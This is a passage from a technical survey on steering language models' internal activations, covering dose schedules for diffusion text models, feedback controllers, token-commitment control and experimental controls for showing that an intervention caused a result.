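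In MDLM, topic reached half its growth at step 22 of 1,024 (2% of the run), but sentiment only at step 232 (23%). MDLM generates 1,024 tokens in those steps, so if it fills them in at an even rate, only about 22 tokens are visible when the topic is half formed. Topic also formed early in SEDD, with 75% of its growth in the first eighth of the run. In the deepest layer studied in LLaDA, 72% of sentiment growth came in the first eighth, while topic and style growth was more spread out. Dream showed no growth in any attribute until the final quarter.

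This growth in feature activity doesn't show that an attribute has become hard to change, although Zhou and colleagues call it "commitment". In Stable Diffusion, Tinaz and colleagues could predict an image's layout at the first step and still override it. Rulli and colleagues found a progress signal in LLaDA and Dream, so feature activity may also rise simply because more words are visible. Subtracting the growth of the same features in texts that lack the attribute would remove some of this effect, but the procedure doesn't include that step.

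Early in MDLM's runs, topic features were more active at masked positions than at filled ones, which may mean that the model represents the topic of words before generating them. Sentiment features in layer 5 were at first active almost entirely at filled positions. This difference matters for steering because an edit can directly change only tokens that are still masked. An edit at a filled position can act only through other tokens that attend to it.

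### How to divide the dose

Zhou and colleagues justify concentrating the dose with a budget argument. Suppose a dose α(t) at step t adds s(t)α(t) to the attribute and does ½c(t)α(t)² of damage, where damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities with and without steering. This divergence is zero without steering and never negative, so it starts out flat and grows with the square of a small dose. Doubling the dose at a step therefore doubles its effect but quadruples its damage.

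Over the whole run,

effect = Σ s(t)α(t), and damage = ½ Σ c(t)α(t)².

Increasing the dose at step t by a tiny amount ε adds s(t)ε to the effect and c(t)α(t)ε to the damage. If the ratio of these two were higher at one step than at another, moving some of the dose to the better step would give more effect for the same damage. The best schedule therefore has the same ratio at every step, which means

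α(t) = λ·s(t)/c(t),

where the constant λ sets the overall strength. Putting this schedule and a constant dose into the two sums, with equal total damage, gives

best effect / uniform effect = √[(Σ s(t)²/c(t)) · (Σ c(t))] / Σ s(t).

If s/c is the same at every step, the ratio is 1 and a uniform schedule is already the best. With equal costs, two small cases show how much uneven effects matter:

| Effect per unit of dose, s | Uniform dose | Effect | Best dose for the same damage | Effect |
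|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | (1.34, 0.45) | 4.47 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

The best schedule increases the effect by 12% in the first case and doubles it in the second. If the effect stays at its original level, the damage falls by 20% in the first case and 75% in the second.

A wrong guess about timing, though, can make steering less effective than a uniform schedule. Reversing the doses in the first case to (0.45, 1.34) gives an effect of 2.68, a third less than the uniform schedule gives. Without a reasonable idea of when steering works, it is safer to spread the dose evenly.

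### What the derivation assumes

The argument treats the steps as independent, so that a dose at one step doesn't change s or c at another. This soon fails in the keeper example, because once steering has produced "penalty", the model will probably continue with football by itself, so further steering towards sport gains little. The total damage over a run equals the sum of the damage at each step only if one measures each step on the texts that the steered run reaches. Zhou and colleagues use unsteered texts instead, which is a good approximation only for small doses.

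At α = 1, steering shifts each feature by the average difference between the two contrasting sets of texts, and the experiments used values up to 20. At that strength, there is little reason to expect the effect to grow linearly with α or the damage to grow with α².

Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure s or c. Their adaptive schedule uses feature growth as a proxy for s/c and divides each block's share of that growth by the largest share. The shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, which multiply α. This gives the best schedule if growth is proportional to s/c. They call their conditions for the proxy plausible but not formally verified. A direct check would be to steer in only one block at a time and record how much that increases control and reduces quality.

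### Adaptive and uniform schedules compared

Zhou and colleagues steered each of the three attributes alone and in every combination. They measured control as a classifier's average confidence that a text had the target attribute. For quality they mainly used perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds the text less surprising. On LLaDA, where repetitive text can have misleadingly low perplexity, they used a language model's fluency ratings from 1 to 5. For each schedule, they chose the α that gave the most control without failing a minimum standard of quality. The results for single attributes were:

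| Model | Control, uniform | Control, adaptive | Quality measure | Unsteered | Uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | perplexity | 46.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | perplexity | 48.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | perplexity | 8.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | fluency | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |

MDLM is the clearest success. The adaptive schedule gave almost the same control and removed about two thirds of the increase in perplexity. (MDLM's text is poor even without steering. Its unsteered fluency was 2.32, and a rating of 2 means "mostly incoherent".)

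The rule for choosing α exaggerates some of these gaps. When control is already near 100%, the rule can select a much larger α for a gain of a tenth of a point, even if that pushes perplexity close to the limit of 100. For example, uniform steering of MDLM's topic reached 99.9% control at a perplexity of 97.2, and a smaller α might have achieved nearly the same control at a much lower perplexity.

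Comparing the schedules at equal control avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues interpolated between the tested doses and found that the adaptive schedule had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons. They also tried a simpler schedule, which applies a constant dose only during the shortest stretch that contains 80% of the growth. The adaptive schedule beat this one in 71.5% of comparisons at equal control, so varying the weights seems to help beyond restricting the period. For image guidance, however, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no benefit from varying the weight gradually.

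At equal quality, however, the adaptive schedule gave more control than the uniform one in only 46.7% of comparisons. This is probably because control stops rising near 100% while perplexity continues to climb. Many comparisons at equal quality would then be between two schedules with almost full control, where tiny differences decide the winner. If more steering always meant more control and worse text, a schedule with better text at equal control would also have more control at equal quality. The percentages also don't show how large the wins were. The adaptive schedule seems useful for reducing damage, but these results give no reason to expect more control from it.

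A third comparison, at equal α, is much less informative. The adaptive schedule had equal or better quality in 97.5% of these cases, but its weights never exceed 1, so at a given α it never steers harder than the uniform schedule and usually less. If one of eight blocks has 71% of the growth, as for topic in MDLM's deepest studied layer, the adaptive schedule adds only 18% as much steering in total as the uniform schedule.

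### Did the budget argument predict the gains?

If costs are equal and growth measures s exactly, the square of the predicted gain is

η = K Σ w(b)²,

where K is the number of blocks and w(b) is each block's share of the growth. Zhou and colleagues calculated η for each attribute and compared it with the improvement in quality. In MDLM, η was 1.44 for sentiment, 1.57 for style and 2.58 for topic, and perplexity improved by 29%, 51% and 65%. The order matched in SEDD and LLaDA too, though not fully in Dream. Random rankings would agree this well across the four models less than 1% of the time.

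I don't think this confirms the budget argument, because the improvements were averaged at equal α. Concentrated growth leads to lower weights in most blocks, so an attribute with a high η also receives less steering in total. Its text would probably suffer less even if the schedule concentrated on the wrong steps. A good control would shuffle the weights among the blocks, which changes the timing but keeps the total steering the same.

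The prediction also depends on which layer is used to compute η. In LLaDA, Zhou and colleagues report the lowest η for sentiment, at 1.68, and sentiment improved least. But in the deepest layer they studied, 72% of sentiment growth fell in one of eight blocks, which alone gives an η of at least 8 × 0.72² = 4.1. Growth for topic and style was more spread out in that layer, so its profile would have predicted the largest improvement for sentiment instead of the smallest.

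### Why Dream and LLaDA did worse

Zhou and colleagues compared the adaptive schedule with the better of its two rivals in 28 combinations of model and target, with each schedule at its chosen α. The adaptive schedule's quality was significantly better in 22, slightly better in two and worse in four. According to the paper's text, all four worse results were on Dream, but its detailed results show three on Dream and one on MDLM. In the MDLM case, which involved steering sentiment and style together, the adaptive schedule had slightly higher perplexity (81.2 against 79.1) but gave more control over both attributes.

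The three exceptions on Dream all combine topic with another attribute, and they seem to come from too much topic steering. Topic features differ more between contrasting texts than sentiment features do, so the same α pushes topic harder. In a second version of each schedule, Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by steering less on attributes that are easier to steer. For sentiment and topic on Dream, the correction lowered the adaptive schedule's perplexity from 48.5 to 13.3, below the 17.9 of a uniform schedule with the same correction. The corrected adaptive schedule also had lower perplexity in the other two cases.

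Zhou and colleagues attribute Dream's late growth to the model's origin as an ordinary language model, but their settings suggest a simpler cause. Dream filled 64 positions in 256 steps. If it filled each position once, at least 192 steps filled nothing. If the sampler decides how many positions to fill at each step by dividing the number of masks by the number of steps left and rounding down, it would fill none until 64 steps remain, at the start of the final quarter. Dream receives no step number, so its activations can't change while the text stays the same, and the features would show no growth before then.

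This would also explain why Dream benefited less than its high η values suggest. Activation edits during idle steps do not change the text, so a uniform schedule would lose nothing by steering then. The two schedules would differ in effect only in the last two blocks. For topic, an η of 5.01 implies that growth divides about 3 to 1 between those blocks, as in the first worked case, so the predicted gain is only 12%. For style, it is about 1%. Counting the tokens that Dream commits at each step would test this explanation.

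On LLaDA, the adaptive schedule produced more fluent text but reduced control by about ten points. Most of the loss was in sentiment, which fell from 97.7% to 85.4%, and style, which fell from 87.4% to 69.8%. The chosen α for both was 20, the highest that Zhou and colleagues tested. Topic, whose chosen α was 18, lost less than one point. The adaptive schedule may therefore have needed a larger α. Testing values above 20 would show whether it can recover the lost control and still produce more fluent text.

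### Which tokens to steer

Wang and colleagues also steered Dream and LLaDA with SAE features, but at equal strength in all 30 denoising steps. They steered either all token positions or only those still masked. At each steered position, they added the feature's direction, multiplied by α and by a scale set for each sample. They compared Dream and LLaDA with two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

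Wang and colleagues scored each edit by adding the increase in the target concept to 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity. In the deepest layer tested, Dream's best score was 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen. In one middle layer, Qwen scored higher, at 0.14 compared with 0.11 for Dream. They conclude that steering during diffusion is often more effective than steering an ordinary model. They didn't test steering at only some of the 30 steps, so we can't tell from the scores whether repeated editing is the reason for the difference.

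The scores also can't show which positions are best to steer, because Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream but only masked ones in LLaDA. In a separate test on Dream, for which they give no scores, they limited the edit to 5, 10 or 15 selected positions at each step. When they steered with a feature for audio equipment, the example texts contained more words such as "speakers" and "channel" as the number of positions rose. They also varied the number of denoising steps. In their examples, 10 steps produced repetitive mentions of the steered concept, while 50 steps produced smoother text with a weaker effect.

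Steering only masked positions also acts as a schedule, because the number of edits falls as the model fills positions. If a model fills 30 positions one at a time, masked-only steering makes 30 edits at the first step, 29 at the next and one at the last, for a total of 465. Steering every position at every step makes 900. Comparing the two methods at the same α therefore changes the positions, the timing and the total dose together.

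A more useful experiment would test the uniform and adaptive schedules in the same model, steering either all positions or only the masked ones, with α adjusted to give equal control in every condition. If steering all positions produced worse text, the edits to filled positions would mostly be causing damage, whereas if it produced better text, they would be an efficient way to influence the tokens still to be generated.

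## Should an intervention be fixed in advance or respond to the state?

Zhou and colleagues set all their schedules, including the ones they called adaptive, before the run began. A text that already had the desired topic after a few steps therefore got the same steering as one that had drifted away from it. The alternative is feedback, which measures the state at each iteration and computes the correction from it.

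Some of the edits already described work this way, such as removing a direction or setting an SAE feature to a chosen level. With d of length 1, the general form is

h ← h + g(β − h·d)d,

where β is the target strength and g is the gain, the share of the remaining error to correct. Removal is the case β = 0 and g = 1. Adding αd is different because it ignores h·d. In a comparison in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), methods that solved for the target strength separately at each token hit it almost exactly, while methods with one strength for all tokens matched it only on average.

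### Why a fixed push can overshoot

Suppose the state is a single number x that starts at 0, should reach 10, and carries over unchanged between iterations. We can add 2 every time, or add g(10 − x):

| Iteration | Fixed push of 2 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.5 | Gain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.99 | 9.99 | −567 |

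The fixed push reaches the target at iteration 5 and then moves past it. With feedback, each iteration multiplies the remaining error by 1 − g, where g is the gain. A gain of up to 1 never overshoots, a gain between 1 and 2 overshoots but settles, and a gain above 2 makes the error grow.

If the loop also multiplies x by a factor a at each iteration, a fixed push of 1 makes x settle at 10 when a is 0.9 but at 20 when a is 0.95. With feedback at a gain of 0.5, x settles at 8.3 and 9.1. Feedback is much less sensitive to the value of a, but x always stops short of the target, because the correction gets smaller as x approaches it while the loop keeps shrinking x. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller corrects for this by adding a term for the accumulated past error. It also adds a term for the latest change in the error, to limit overshoot.

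Out-of-date measurements also make the loop less stable. If the error is one iteration old and a is 1, the highest stable gain drops from 2 to 1, and with a gain of 0.5, x now rises to 12.5 before it settles.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) reports overshoot in a robot-control model that runs again at every timestep. Setting ten neurons to a chosen strength raised the robot's arm, but in one task a fixed strength drove the arm into the top of the microwave it was supposed to put a mug in. Strong fixed settings cut task success to as little as 1.8%, while a PID controller based on the arm's height kept it close to the unsteered 71.4%. A weaker fixed setting would also have done less harm, so a fair comparison needs fixed and feedback steering that raise the arm equally far.

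### A feedback controller inside a language model

In ordinary language models, researchers have mostly applied control theory across layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that common steering methods correspond to proportional control and leave a lasting error, and it added the integral and derivative terms of a PID controller. But the method computes its steering vectors in advance from average activations, so every prompt gets the same ones. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) points out that this makes the method effectively open-loop, meaning it doesn't respond to the current run.

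Their own controller, A-LQR, does respond. At each layer, it adds the following to the newest token's activation z:

u = (β − v·z)Kv.

Here v is the feature's direction, β is its target strength at that layer, and K is a matrix that replaces the gain. The method chooses K to keep both the later errors and the corrections small, using the layers' Jacobians to predict how a correction will spread. It computes K once, so only the measured error changes at run time. This relies on a layer having similar Jacobians on different prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity reached about 0.8 (out of 1) in early and late layers but was lower in the middle.

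The stability argument follows the deviation δ from a reference run. If A is a layer's Jacobian, then

δ(next layer) = (A − K)δ + new error.

If A − K shrinks deviations, earlier errors fade. If the deviation is a single number, and each layer multiplies it by at most c < 1 and adds an error of at most w, then the deviation after n layers is at most cⁿδ(0) + w/(1 − c). The error added at each layer includes a nonlinear part that can grow with the square of the deviation, so the guarantee weakens when the state is far from the reference.

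The theorem assumes that the controller corrects the whole deviation, but the steering formula measures and corrects only the error along v. Deviations in other directions can still grow, and later layers may turn them into new errors along v.

Skifstad and colleagues tested how often models continued 1,000 prompts with toxic text:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, toxic | Perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, toxic | Perplexity |
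|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.14% | 6.74 | 4.16% | 8.95 |
| Vectors fixed in advance (Mean-AcT) | 0.72% | 7.92 | 0.50% | 8.70 |
| PID with live feedback | 0.66% | 8.10 | 0.80% | 11.68 |
| A-LQR | 0.12% | 8.35 | 0.18% | 12.26 |

A-LQR produced the least toxic text, but live feedback alone doesn't seem to explain this, since the PID controller had the same kind of target and did about as well as fixed vectors. The choice of K probably matters more. A-LQR can reduce a model's general ability, however. In Qwen-2.5-14B, it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53% to 76%, but accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 78.8% to 71.7%.

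These were all single-pass models. A looped model would need a K for each virtual layer. Feedback could still suit Ouro well, because when a later loop partly restores a concept that an edit had replaced, the controller would correct only the part that came back.

### Learning a correction from the previous draft

When the aim is a true answer, there is no simple quantity like arm height to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, instead trained a network to produce the corrections for the text diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. It works from the model's previous draft, which consists of the committed tokens plus the model's best guess at every masked position. At each denoising step after the first, TRACESTEER:

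1. runs the prompt and the previous draft through the frozen model up to layer 16, giving activations Z
2. runs the prompt and the actual, partly masked text up to the same layer, giving H
3. uses a trained attention module to compute a correction ΔH for each position from H and Z
4. uses a small trained gate to choose a strength γ between 0 and 1, based on the step number and the model's average uncertainty in the previous step
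5. continues the run from H + γΔH and commits the most confident predictions.

They trained the module and gate on 572 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The loss is the steered model's error in predicting the masked tokens of a correct answer, plus a penalty proportional to ‖ΔH‖²/‖H‖². At test time, the method has no correct answer to measure errors against, so it relies on having learned which drafts need which corrections.

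Another language model judged the answers to 122 held-out questions:

| Version | LLaDA, true | LLaDA, informative | Dream, true | Dream, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.2% | 82.0% | 49.2% | 70.5% |
| Fixed vector | 50.0% | 84.4% | 54.1% | 74.6% |
| TRACESTEER | 57.4% | 89.3% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| without the previous draft | 50.0% | 84.4% | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| with a constant strength | 45.9% | 83.6% | 47.6% | 74.7% |
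| without the size penalty | 11.5% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 50.2% |

LLaDA gave only ten more true answers (70 instead of 60), which could be partly luck. The multiple-choice results are more convincing. LLaDA ranked a true answer above all the false ones 43.4% of the time with TRACESTEER and 22.1% of the time without steering.

LLaDA kept most of that gain without the previous draft, scoring 41.0%. The draft mattered more in Dream, which scored 24.6% unsteered, 27.0% steered without the draft and 36.9% steered with it. Longer histories of past drafts gave no consistent benefit. A module trained only on TruthfulQA did more than memorize answers, because it also improved both models on five other benchmarks.

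The size penalty had the largest effect on open-ended answers. Without it, LLaDA's answers were mostly neither true nor informative, so a correction that responds to the state can be just as excessive as a fixed one. The gate clearly beat a constant strength, but this doesn't show that the strength has to respond to each run. In the example Zhang and colleagues plot, the strength mostly falls during the run, and a falling schedule set in advance might work as well.

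### Changing which tokens become permanent

In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues at Stanford University steer text with a separate scoring model rather than by editing activations. The scoring model influences which predictions become permanent, so that useful words are kept early and shape the rest of the text.

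Their commitment order ranks each masked position i by

r(i) = λq(i) + (1 − λ)c(i),

where q is the model's confidence in its predicted token and c is that token's contribution to the target. To find c, they delete the token from the draft, see how far the target score drops, and rescale the drops at that step to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the target is negative sentiment, the draft is "The blender is truly terrible" with a score of 0.90, and the last three words are still provisional. With λ = 0.75:

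| Token | Confidence q | Score without it | Drop | Contribution c | Rank value r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| truly | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| terrible | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.85 |

The sampler commits "terrible", although the model is more confident about "is". At λ = 0.9, "is" would win by 0.86 to 0.82.

The other control, the commitment budget, sets how many tokens the sampler commits at each step, from one to three. It compares the draft's target score and the model's confidence with their usual values at that stage of a run, then combines the two comparisons with a weight λ as before. Higher values commit more tokens, so a promising draft becomes permanent sooner. For example, if the score is higher than in 90% of calibration runs and the confidence is higher than in 30%, the sampler commits three tokens when only the score counts,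 one when only confidence counts, and two when they count equally.

Aigueperse and colleagues tested the order control on 300 product reviews, with LLaDA committing one token at each of 60 steps and no activation steering:

| Commitment order | Negative-sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only (λ = 1) | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| Equal mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 10.6 |
| Target contribution only (λ = 0) | 0.70 | 12.5 |
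| Random | 0.41 | 13.1 |

The equal mixture produces most of the available change with a small rise in perplexity. Random order does far worse, so the gain doesn't come simply from ignoring confidence.

To test the budget control, they built a random schedule that took the same average number of steps but had no access to the scorer. The results for the same sentiment task, again without activation steering, were:

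| What sets the budget | Target score, compared with random | Perplexity, compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | +0.14 | +1.6 |
| Equal mixture | +0.02 | −1.5 |
| Confidence | −0.04 | −4.6 |

The adaptive budget never did worse than the random schedule on both fluency and target score at once in 45 comparisons, which covered 15 combinations of model, target and activation steering at three weights each. This is weak evidence for the adaptive budget, because a method that only traded fluency for target score would get the same result. The adaptive budget did better on both measures in at least six of the comparisons.

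Controlling the order seems more useful than controlling the budget when there is time for all 60 steps. With λ = 0.75, order control reached a score of 0.53 at a perplexity of 10.5, while the score-driven budget reached 0.51 at 18.7. The budget is faster, as adaptive runs took about 33 steps in a timing test.

### What feedback costs

Feedback requires extra computation at every step. TRACESTEER runs the draft through half of LLaDA's 32 layers an extra time, and its module and gate add 269 million parameters. The commitment budget needs one scorer call per step and added 8.5% to the running time. The order control also scores the draft with each provisional token removed. It scores 1,890 texts for one 60-token answer and takes 48.9% more time. Using that time to generate extra answers and keep the best one did no better, with a sentiment score of 0.48 at a perplexity of 10.9.

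Choosing between whole continuations can take even more compute. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes a system that writes about a changing sea by feeding its own text back in. At each step, it generates one continuation for every steering setting and keeps the one whose probe score is closest to the desired wind force.

The accuracy of the measurement matters more than how much computation it takes. An arm's height is easy to measure correctly, but a sentiment classifier can be wrong, and feedback will then push the output towards text that exploits its mistakes. One image caption from the Stanford experiments described a "small, insignificant, dry, dirty, and possibly dead plant" and scored 0.9996 for negative sentiment. The string of adjectives produced a high score, whether or not a reader would find the caption especially negative.

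To check whether the method had exploited the original classifier, Aigueperse and colleagues rescored the same texts with other classifiers. On the reviews, the sentiment score rose from 0.35 to 0.63 under the original classifier and from 0.26 to 0.40 under the new one. The smaller rise doesn't prove exploitation, because the two scales differ. Every tested ordering of the weights also stayed the same. Human ratings would be a better check, because two classifiers can share a weakness.

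Feedback also makes it harder to tell what caused a result. Suppose a controller applies a total dose of 2 on one prompt and 8 on another, and the text with the larger dose is worse. The larger dose may have made the text worse, or the prompt may have been harder to steer and needed more correction. A learned correction can also add information, as the learned maps between loops can. If TRACESTEER produces a true answer, we can't tell whether LLaDA already had the fact or the trained module supplied it.

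A useful control is to record the corrections from each run and replay them on a different prompt. This keeps their sizes and timing but breaks their connection to the state. If the replayed corrections work just as well, a fixed intervention would have been enough. For experiments about what a direction does, I would start with a fixed intervention, because every run then gets the same treatment. Feedback makes more sense for controlling a model in use, especially when the same intervention has very different effects on different inputs and the quantity to control is easy to measure.

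## How can one show that the intended change caused the result?

Even a fixed intervention, which treats every run alike, can change an answer for reasons other than the intended change. The software may have made the edit in the wrong loop, a random change may have worked just as well, or the edit may have put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Each possibility needs a different check. It makes sense to check the software first, because controls can't show that the intended change caused the result if the edit is in the wrong place.

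### Checking that the edit happens where it should

Most software for editing activations uses a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs. In Ouro, a hook on layer 30 runs four times per token, so an edit meant for the second loop will happen in every loop unless the hook counts its runs. A hook that records activations has to count them too. Otherwise it may keep only the last loop's values, and someone could mistake a direction extracted from loop 4 for one from loop 2.

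Wang and Reid describe three more faults, none of which produces an error message:

- Huginn's code can run some iterations without tracking gradients. If the user passes it a single number of iterations, it tracks none of them, and every Jacobian through the loop comes out as exactly zero. A researcher could mistake this for a loop that erases all disturbances.
- Huginn starts from fresh random numbers, so two runs differ even without an edit. Wang and Reid set the same random seed before every run.
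- Gradient checkpointing saves memory by running layers a second time when computing gradients. The extra firings advance the hook's counter, which then assigns later firings to the wrong virtual layers.

To catch such faults, they checked that a layer produced different activations each time it ran, that the last recorded state reproduced the model's output exactly, that repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical, and that no iteration had a zero Jacobian.

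An intervention needs two further tests. The first uses a dose of zero, at which the edited run should match an ordinary run exactly. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, confirmed this for text generated by Llama-3.1-70B. A hook that never runs would also pass this test, so the second uses a small non-zero dose and compares the state just before and just after every firing of the layer. For an edit at layer 30 of Ouro's second loop, the hook should add αd at virtual layer 78 and nothing at virtual layers 30, 126 and 174. Comparing the edited run with an unedited one wouldn't reveal an extra firing after virtual layer 78, because the two runs already differ from that point on.

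### Comparing the edit with random directions

The simplest control for an ablation is to remove the directions of unrelated words, as Wang and Reid did. Another control is to remove a random subspace, and the fairest one to choose shortens the state as much as the real ablation does.

For steering, researchers often compare the chosen direction with random vectors of the same length. Equal length doesn't mean equal disturbance, because a network may barely respond to a random vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead adjusted the dose c of each direction v until it changed the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.1. For small doses this divergence is roughly

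½c²·vᵀFv,

where F describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction. If one direction has four times the sensitivity vᵀFv of another, it should get half the dose.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They had built it by averaging the differences between paired examples. It raised their score by 4.23. They compared it with three sets of 320 random directions:

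| How they drew the random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Stronger than the real direction | Cosine with the real direction of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| from all directions equally | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| from the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| by flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Even the first set averaged 26.5% of the real direction's effect, so part of any steering result may come simply from disturbing the model. The second set had a much larger effect, which suggests that ordinary random vectors are a weak control.

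The third set's directions can lie close to the same line as the real one, even though this set looks like the strictest control because it uses the same examples and procedure and scrambles only which member of a pair is which. If all the pair differences point roughly the same way, flipping signs leaves most of the result on the same line. In the extreme case where all the differences are identical, every scrambled direction is either the original or its exact opposite. Adding more pairs doesn't solve this. All four scrambled directions that beat the real one had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these cosines, which requires no further model runs. One could also subtract the part of each scrambled direction that lies along the real one.

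*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes another way to make random vectors more natural, which is to push an activation towards a random point from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations. The paper compares this with pushing towards an activation recorded on another prompt, which is about as far away. In a looped model, the mean and covariance should come from the same iteration as the edit, since the state can change in size and shape over the run.

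These controls can't show whether a direction is labeled correctly. On new questions, Luo and colleagues' directions made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong, in two models and with each of two scoring methods. In three of these four cases, they also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. The directions therefore seem to make the model disagree with the user rather than favor the correct answer. Tests that used only prompts with mistaken users would have missed this.

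### When a control includes only the successes

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether single tokens of written reasoning contain enough information to solve a school maths problem. They copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer at once, and counted the patch as a success if the final answer was right. As a control, they took about 65,000 successful patches in LLaMA 3.1 8B and rotated each vector away from its original direction without changing its length:

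| Cosine with the original vector | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that disturbance alone accounts for about a fifth of the effect and the content of the state for the rest. This estimate is unreliable because they kept only the patches that had succeeded. In the full experiment, real patches succeeded about 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. Suppose the content made no difference and any vector had a 25% chance of leading to the right answer. The original patches would still score 100% in this test because they were selected for success, while the random vectors would score 25%. A gradual decline between these scores as the vector is rotated further from the original would also be unsurprising, since a slightly rotated vector usually has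 much the same effect as the original.

They left out the failed patches because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance, but a fair comparison needs to include those chance successes. It would test random vectors at every position, including those where the real patch failed, and compare their overall success rate with that of the real patches.

### The right edit in the wrong place

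Applying the same edit at a different iteration shows whether timing matters, as it did for Huginn's concept swaps. If the edit fails there, measuring the concept immediately after the edit helps to tell whether the direction didn't work at that iteration or whether later iterations removed the change.

One can also patch the wrong tokens. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the states of written reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and measured the drop D in the log-probability of the answer. They then did the same at equally many random other tokens, giving a drop C. Apart from safeguards for very small values, their score is

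(D − C)/(D + C),

or zero if C is larger than D. With D = 0.6 and C = 0.2, the score is 0.5. With D = C = 0.6, it is zero, because patching the reasoning did no more harm than patching anything else.

### Following the change through later iterations

An edit's immediate effect on the state may be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Johnson and colleagues studied how often Llama-3.1-70B repeats itself. They found a direction that separates the hidden states of its most and least repetitive texts, and measured the state's position along it. Then they steered the model along this direction and along four others at right angles to it. Over 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in repetition correlated at 0.842 with the later change in position, but only at 0.199 with the immediate change.

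The low figure is partly a result of the design. Four of the five directions were at right angles to the coordinate, so edits along them barely moved it at first, and the immediate change could predict little about them. The high figure doesn't establish that the coordinate caused the repetition, because by the later measurement the model's input included text it had already generated, and the repetition might have shifted the coordinate instead. A looped transformer allows a cleaner test because one can follow a single token through all the loops before the model generates any text.

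They read the coordinate just before each new push. This timing is worth copying because reading it just afterwards would count the latest push as part of the lasting effect.

A disturbance can also last simply because the experimenter wrote it into the state. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran GPT-4o mini on its own output for 30 steps, injected some text partway through, and checked whether the run ended in a different cluster of similar texts from an undisturbed run. In some of these loops, each output replaces the whole previous input. Kaplanski disturbed them in two ways:

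- Overwrite: the injected text takes the place of the model's output, so it becomes the next state by definition. Nearly all runs ended in a different cluster.
- Insert: the model reads the injected text for one step, but its own reply becomes the next state. Only 12% to 32% of runs switched.

Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the overwriting and not from the model's response. In loops that add each output to a growing transcript, the two methods differed by only 14 to 34 percentage points, instead of 60 to 80.

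Adding αd to the state of a looped transformer changes later states directly, because the residual stream carries αd forward even if no layer responds to it. To isolate the layers' response, one could add αd to the input of one iteration and subtract it from the output. Any remaining difference from an unsteered run comes from the layers. This works best in networks that don't rescale the state between those two points.

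Runs can also diverge without any disturbance, because of random sampling alone. In Kaplanski's main transcript experiment, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Injecting 400 tokens of fitting text raised this to about 67%, a net effect of about 32 percentage points. Only about 16% of runs moved to a new cluster immediately and were still there at the end, partly because the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters and soon dropped the injected text. Experiments that edit Huginn or a diffusion model also need to measure how often unedited runs with different seeds disagree.

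A change may last and still play no part in the answer. The pause-as-thought model, for example, showed Coconut's search-like pattern without any feedback. Shih and colleagues tested whether their puzzle model used its state by copying in a state from another run. They chose the state so that applying the current move to it would give a different result from the other run's next result. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other run's result in 20%, while guessing between the two would give 50% each. The edit had therefore given the model a state to work from and not just an answer to repeat.

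### Why an edit may have no effect

A null result has at least six possible explanations:

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Keep only the questions it answers correctly without an edit |
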